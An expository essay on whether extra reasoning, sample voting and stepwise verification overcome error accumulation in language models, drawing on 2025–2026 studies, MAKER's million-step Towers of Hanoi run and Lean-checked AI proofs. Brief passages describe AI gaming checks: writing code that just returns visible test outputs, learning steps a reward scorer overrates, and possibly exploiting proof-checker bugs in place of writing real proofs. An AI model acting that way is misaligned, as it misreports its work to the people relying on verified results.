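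In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model keeps reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Each time the model tried to stop, they removed the end marker and added "Wait". They used three distillations of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In every case, accuracy rose at first and then fell. On the grade-school problems, the smallest model's accuracy went from 82.2% with an average of 385 reasoning tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then down to 70.3% with about 16,000. Splitting 16,000 tokens among several independent chains of reasoning and taking a vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending one chain.

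They argue that even the early gain is an illusion, because longer reasoning merely spreads the model's answers more widely. In their simplified picture, the answers are points on a line that follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve. If the two centres are a distance d apart and s is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

(1/√(2πs)) × exp(−d²/(2s))

This is highest when s = d². If a model's answers cluster in the wrong place, some spread helps because more answers land near the target, but with too much spread, fewer do. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the final answers rose as the researchers added more "Wait"s, slowly at first and then steeply.

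The steep rise may well explain the later decline, but the account of the early gain is less convincing. If its answers had only become more random, a model that was right 82% of the time should have lost accuracy on many questions. A more natural explanation is that the model found some of its mistakes.

The experiment also forced models to continue when they were ready to answer, which is different from letting them write a long chain because the problem requires it. It shows that repeatedly adding "Wait" is a poor use of tokens. ParaThinker's results suggest that extra tokens also help little when models end their own chains, since its single chains gained almost nothing beyond 32,000 tokens.

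### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

In principle, voting should work badly when a model fails because it settled on a wrong approach early, since most samples may repeat the same mistake. It should work better when the model fails because it was still uncertain at the end, since the samples should then disagree.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tried to distinguish these cases using the token probabilities of a single chain. They measured uncertainty, for example as entropy or the gap between the two most likely tokens, over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and over the whole chain. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these measures whether the final answer was wrong. They called the failures "committed" if an opening section predicted them better than the whole chain did, and "persistent uncertainty"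 if the whole chain was the better predictor.

Of 23 cases, most of them a model paired with a benchmark, 14 were classified as committed and 9 as persistent. The same model could fail in both ways. Qwen3.5-122B's failures were classified as committed on MATH-500 but as persistent on graduate-level science questions and programming.

The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is fairly weak. In the committed cases, the best opening section beat the whole chain by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The opening section did better in all 14, but that was a condition for calling them committed. Three of the nine persistent cases were too close to call. The labels also describe a whole set of problems, so a developer cannot use them to tell whether the model has committed itself on a particular one.

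Thoria and colleagues tested the implications for voting by drawing 15 samples per GPQA Diamond question from one model with committed failures and two with persistent uncertainty. In all three models, agreement among the samples predicted errors much better than the uncertainty of a single chain, scoring about 0.78 compared with 0.42. Combining the two measures raised the score by 0.026 for the committed model and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the others. If commitment made agreement misleading, the committed model should have gained most from adding single-chain uncertainty, but it gained least. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable with 198 questions.

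Single-chain uncertainty can help developers decide when voting is unnecessary. For the committed model, they could have skipped the extra samples on the 30% of questions where it was most confident and missed almost none of the errors. For the other two models, the share was about 20%.

### Whether wrong answers scatter

Voting works best when each failed chain goes wrong in its own way. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a related and strong case for sampling in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They found that for many problems on which greedy decoding failed, a handful of samples included a correct solution. In a test of summaries that had to meet requirements such as length and style, choosing the best of eight samples raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 48% to 64%, but raised the small model Phi-2's only from 30% to 35%.

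These results show that a model can do more than greedy decoding reveals, but not that its wrong answers vary from sample to sample. A right answer may appear among the samples even if all the wrong ones are identical. Also, one of the three reasoning benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where lucky guesses are common.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured directly how often errors agree. The measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random from a model's samples, are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, this is

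C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The next table shows C averaged over the problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
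|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

Two wrong answers to the same ten-option question agreed 59% to 77% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options. Errors on these questions therefore tended to fall on the same option. On AIME, where far more wrong answers are possible, most pairs of wrong answers differed.

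With reasoning, wrong answers agreed more often in all ten comparisons. Selection could explain part of this, because a reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong, and those may be the ones with a tempting mistake. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and reasoning still increased agreement in all nine cases with enough problems. In the tenth, AMC with the larger model, only seven problems qualified, so the jump from 16% to 59% means little. Mistakes in the official answers could also contribute, since a good model would keep giving the same correct answer, which would be marked wrong.

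C also gives a range for how probable the right answer must be for voting to find it. With enough samples, the right answer wins if its probability exceeds m/(1 + m), where m is the most common wrong answer's share of all wrong answers. Because m lies between C and √C, this threshold is between 9% and 24% for a problem with C = 0.1, and between 33% and 41% for one with C = 0.5.

Even so, reasoning did not make voting less useful overall. Voting risks failing mainly when fewer than half of a model's samples are right, and reasoning reduced the average share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across all eight models in the study, voting still gave the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both groups. When most samples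 were right, voting almost never gave a wrong answer.

Agreement among samples can also give false assurance. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. This figure is approximate because the data came from runs that students submitted separately, with no record of the exact model version. Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

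Giving confident samples more weight does not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. After Althoubi controlled for other signals, high confidence in Qwen3-8B's final answer was associated with correct answers when the model did not reason first, but with wrong answers when it did. A plausible reason is that the chain of reasoning has already committed the model to an answer, so its confidence reflects what the chain says more than whether the answer is correct.

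Voting across different models would help if they made different mistakes. They may not. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang and others, as evidence that different models respond to open-ended prompts in similar ways. But models that write similar stories may still make different errors in mathematics.

### Why a higher temperature does not restore variety

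Raising the temperature to make samples more varied would not help much in the opening example. If temperature acted directly on the answers, it would bring 0.40 and 0.35 closer together but could never put the right answer ahead, and it would give more probability to the scattered wrong ones. In practice it acts on every token, which creates further problems.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues identify two conditions a model must meet for its samples to be both varied and valid. A model has order calibration if every valid next token is more probable than every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that continue from it.

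Models often fail the first condition. When Qwen3.5-35B was writing a very short story that began with "In", its most likely continuation was "In 2045". The 507th candidate gave "Inebriated by the scent of rain", which led to a story that the judge model gave a perfect score. The next candidate was a pair of Chinese characters that produced a garbled sentence. Another good opening, "In Darth Vader's castle", ranked below 35,000 other candidates. Any rule that keeps only the most likely tokens must therefore either lose good openings or let in bad ones. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better.

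These losses compound. The researchers prove that the share of valid texts a rule can reach while keeping its output valid shrinks exponentially with the number of positions that force such a choice. Suppose that at each of 100 positions, a rule must either accept a loss of more than about 1% in validity or discard at least 10% of the valid continuations. If 90% of finished texts have to be valid, the rule can accept the loss in validity at no more than ten positions. It must discard valid continuations at the other 90, which leaves less than 0.01% of the valid texts within reach.

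To see how much the ranking reduces variety, the researchers had a model choose the first two tokens of each output only from tokens they had already found to be valid. The average difference in meaning between outputs rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. The results varied a good deal from prompt to prompt.

Failures of shape can occur even when the model ranks tokens perfectly. When asked for a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked all the valid tokens first but gave a few of them most of the probability. A sampling rule given the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full variety with no invalid answers, because it could remove every invalid token and then safely use a very high temperature. Standard cutoffs, which don't use the number of valid tokens, did worse.

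Most of these tests used stories, jokes, random numbers and similar outputs, and the theorem applies only partly to mathematics. It counts every valid text, including endless rewordings of one solution, whereas a model needs only one correct solution to solve a problem. Losing 99.99% of the valid wordings does no harm if the model keeps at least one wording of each useful method. The closest evidence on reasoning comes from a single programming task, where correct and incorrect programs were mixed together at all levels of probability and a few of the correct ones had most of the probability.

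### Other ways to draw samples

If samples resemble one another because they begin alike, a program can start them with different words, which helped Nguyen and colleagues' small models. With eight samples, for example, it could start four with a word that leads to a solution in prose and four with a word that leads to code, so that both methods are tried even if the model would have chosen prose 99% of the time. This only works if the first word affects the method, and it doesn't correct a false assumption that every method shares.

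Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and others proposed in 2025, instead changes the prompt to request several answers in one response, with a probability for each. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. But the answers are no longer independent. An error in the first may influence the rest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples.

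Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead sharpen the distribution by sampling whole outputs in proportion to a power of their probability. This differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose a model starts with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time, and that A has six equally likely continuations while B has only one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first step, which raises A's share to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete outputs gives A a weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so B's share rises to 73%.

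Sharpening the distribution over whole outputs can therefore change which of two answers is more likely. Applying a temperature to the answers alone cannot. In the opening example, sharpening would favour the right answer if a few likely chains lead to it and many unlikely chains lead to the wrong one. If the wrong answer is the one reached by a few likely chains, sharpening would make it even more dominant.

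## Splitting tasks into steps and checking them from outside

Voting and sharpening work on finished answers, and by then an early error has affected everything after it. A program can instead check each step as soon as the model writes it, delete it if it is wrong, and have the model write it again. The deleted step never enters the prefix, so later steps cannot build on it.

### How a check changes the arithmetic

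Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and that a verifier overlooks a wrong step with probability m and never rejects a correct one. An accepted step is then wrong with probability

e′ = em / (1 − e + em)

If e and m are both 1%, e′ is about 0.01%. A chain of 1,000 steps then has a 90% chance of being free of errors, compared with 0.004% without the verifier, and the model has to write only about 1% more steps. The chance of success still falls exponentially with length, following LeCun's formula with e′ in place of e, but it halves about every 6,900 steps instead of every 69.

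Mistakenly rejecting correct steps mostly slows the model down. If the verifier also rejected half of all correct steps, the model would need about twice as many attempts, and e′ would rise only to 0.0002.

The timing of the check matters much more. If a perfect verifier checks only the finished chain, a model with 99% accuracy per step would have to write an average of about 23,000 complete chains of 1,000 steps before one passed, or 23 million steps in all. If the same verifier checks every step and the model retries those that fail, it needs only 1,010 steps on average. The number of steps the model must write grows exponentially with the length of the chain when the check comes at the end, but only in proportion to the length when every step is checked.

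Even a good verifier is of little use on steps that the model rarely gets right. The next table keeps m at 1%.

| Chance that the model gets the step right | Accepted steps that are right | Attempts per accepted step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 99% | 2 |
| 10% | 92% | 9 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91 |
| 0% | 0% | 100 |

A verifier can only select among the steps a model produces. If the model never produces the right step, it generates new attempts until the verifier accepts a wrong one, which takes 100 attempts on average. A perfect verifier would reject every attempt, so the process would never end.

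The calculation also assumes that the verifier misses errors at random. If it always misses one kind of mistake, m is 1 for that kind and the check does not reduce those mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

In Apple's puzzle study, models failed at the Towers of Hanoi with about eight or more disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write long chains of reasoning.

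Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the position that results, and a program copies both into the next prompt. No call includes any earlier reasoning, so the context is as short at the millionth move as at the first. The error rate per move stayed about the same when the researchers added disks.

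MAKER has no verifier that knows the right move. The program samples several replies to the same prompt and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Let p be the chance that a reply is right, and suppose that all the wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. For a task of s steps,

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

and to succeed with probability t, the system needs a lead of

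k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The next table shows the lead needed for a 90% chance of completing the whole task without an error.

| Accuracy of one reply | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If a model is right 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides the error rate by 99. A task a thousand times as long therefore needs a lead only one or two votes larger. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 replies, and the researchers used a lead of three votes.

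The votes have to be on small steps. Two long lists of moves seldom match exactly, so votes for any one list rarely accumulate, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. By the paper's formulas, giving each call 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy would make a million-step task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

MAKER also discards a reply and requests another if the reply is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, which includes giving a position that does not contain each disk exactly once. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. One of them relied on the false assumption that disk 2 could move while disk 1 was on top of it. The model then found three legal moves where the procedure promised exactly one, identified the contradiction, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Long replies were too rare for discarding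 them to change the average error rate much, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The result is limited because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition, and the model only had to apply a rule that a few lines of code could also apply. The rule is to move disk 1 one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. They chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. In a preliminary test on multiplication, models also split up the problems themselves. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, but multiplication divides into parts more naturally than most problems do.

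Errors also have to be nearly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies the paper shows for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. These replies chose the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate answers and split the votes for wrong answers. If the most likely reply is wrong at even one of a million steps, more votes make failure more certain, as in majority voting over whole answers.

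### What each kind of verifier misses

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, a 2026 theory paper, treats MAKER's voting as a form of random redundancy. Other verifiers judge the content of a step and differ in which errors they can catch.

A process reward model is a network trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a reasoning step is correct. It can judge reasoning on almost any subject, including steps that no program could test. It is weakest on errors that look plausible, and steps that follow properly from a false assumption may well receive high scores. The labels can also be wrong, particularly if another language model wrote them. A system that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will sometimes pick a step because the scorer overrates it. Training a model against such a score makes this worse, because the model can learn to produce the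 steps that the scorer overrates.

Running code gives a definite result, but only for the cases tested. Suppose a model must write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every test list contains positive numbers. A program that sets its maximum to 0 and updates it at each larger number passes all the tests, but it returns 0 for a list containing only −3 and −5. If the model can see the tests, it can also write a program that just returns the expected outputs. Similarly, a numerical check in mathematics can refute a general claim by finding a counterexample, but confirming a million cases does not prove the claim.

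A proof assistant, the strictest of the three, requires a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel checks every proof and rejects any that has a gap, however plausible the argument.

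Lean cannot check whether a theorem's formal statement matches what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed claim and rejects only attempts to prove it. The opposite mistake, a statement that is accidentally easier than intended, is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

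Checking the statement can take a lot of work. In one formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Sometimes the formal theorem is narrower than the paper's result. OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 theorems in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. OpenAI's December work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is a milder case. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers also state that there are infinitely many.

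A model could also try to game Lean. Rute (2025) mentions contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, and bugs in Lean itself. Such cases had been rare until then. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an agent do so unless asked to. The remedies are to run several independent checkers on the same proof and to write checkers that are themselves formally proven correct.

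### The long proofs of autumn 2026

Lean can now check proofs far longer than people could formalise by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. Hales recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had generated in 11 days. That proof was a translation of known mathematics, but the proofs that followed were new.

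OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how long waves can stay sharply focused. 杨 (2026) says in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key idea was a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found a faster algorithm, and the result has a formal proof in Lean 4. According to the paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the printed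 proof. That comparison is the only part Lean cannot check, and copies of a model may well overlook the same discrepancy.

The longest of these proofs is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Without any checking, a model would need to average no more than about one error in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing that many correctly.

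The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement proved is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it long before. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The checkers used an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations. The fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check them on 64 processor threads.

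The files in this proof average about 100 lines. One file can use a theorem from another without repeating its proof, so a model writing the next file needs only the statements it relies on. As in MAKER, the context stays small and a mistake does little damage.

### Agents, samples and tokens behind the proofs

None of these systems relied on one uninterrupted chain. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours for its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to The Next Web. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a combined total of about 100 years. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a 2026 blog post, reports that the paper is 166 pages long and that the Lean verification took 17 hours. For another proof, OpenAI prompted the model to divide its work among up to 64 agents, which Scientific American describes as a known way to reduce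 false proofs and invented references.

Anthropic gives more detail about an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. The second attempt succeeded, but it differed from the first in organisation, depth and amount of checking, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

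Other results took much less computation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens for each result in OpenAI's large release of October. The upper end of that range is many times the context window of current public models, so the work was probably spread over many contexts. The model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. For the rest, there was no correct proof for a verifier to select.

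Where the order of events is known, Lean was mostly used at the end. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, the model found the arguments first and formalised them after people had used it to prepare the manuscripts. The local smoothing proof was also a day older than its Lean version. If a proof is checked only at the end, the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with its length. If 1% of steps contained an uncorrected error, a proof of 1,000 steps would take about 23,000 attempts, or more than a billion tokens at 50 tokens per step. The models must have made far fewer errors than this, or corrected many of them without Lean, whether by rereading their work, running calculations or having other agents criticise it.

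### What this means for LeCun's claim

In mathematics and similar work, the accumulation of errors can be managed in practice with existing models, although LeCun's slide describes it as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". MAKER completed a million dependent steps with an ordinary language model that had not been retrained or redesigned. The proofs of 2026 are also much longer than any plausible error rate per token would allow if errors could not be corrected.

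By LeCun's definition these systems are no longer pure language models, and he had already exempted mathematics and code. But the claim that extra computation is wasted is still wrong, because the systems work by generating more text and more samples. The companies have not released their strongest models, so outsiders have to assume that those models generate text in the same way as the public ones.

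The proofs provide little evidence about recovery within a single chain, because judging that would require the raw reasoning, including the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release come with their prompts and a summary of what the model tried. In some cases, people also guided the model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A mathematician who redirects a search can get a model out of a wrong commitment it would not have left by itself.

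### Tasks without a checker

Proofs in ordinary language give some idea of what happens without a formal check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems from leading mathematicians. After consulting experts, OpenAI believed that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, and noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Eight months later, the company released 722 papers, of which about 55% had no Lean code. Xena reports that three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is under 1% of them, but it counts only the errors that someone has found. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

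Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), it passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean could confirm every step of the formal proof, but no program can check whether an explanation is clear. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a proof of 17 million lines may have no short explanation.

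Most long tasks outside mathematics and programming, such as writing a legal argument, a business plan or a history of a war, have no complete test. Developers can still check parts of the work, for example whether a quotation appears in its source or a column of figures adds up. For the rest, they depend on votes or on models trained as judges.

A verifier can help much less if it doesn't check every step. In the opening example of 1,000 steps, each with 99% accuracy, the chance that the whole chain is free of errors falls from 90% to 33% if the verifier can examine only 900 of them. A perfect verifier would raise it only to 37%, because the model still has to get the 100 unchecked steps right by itself.
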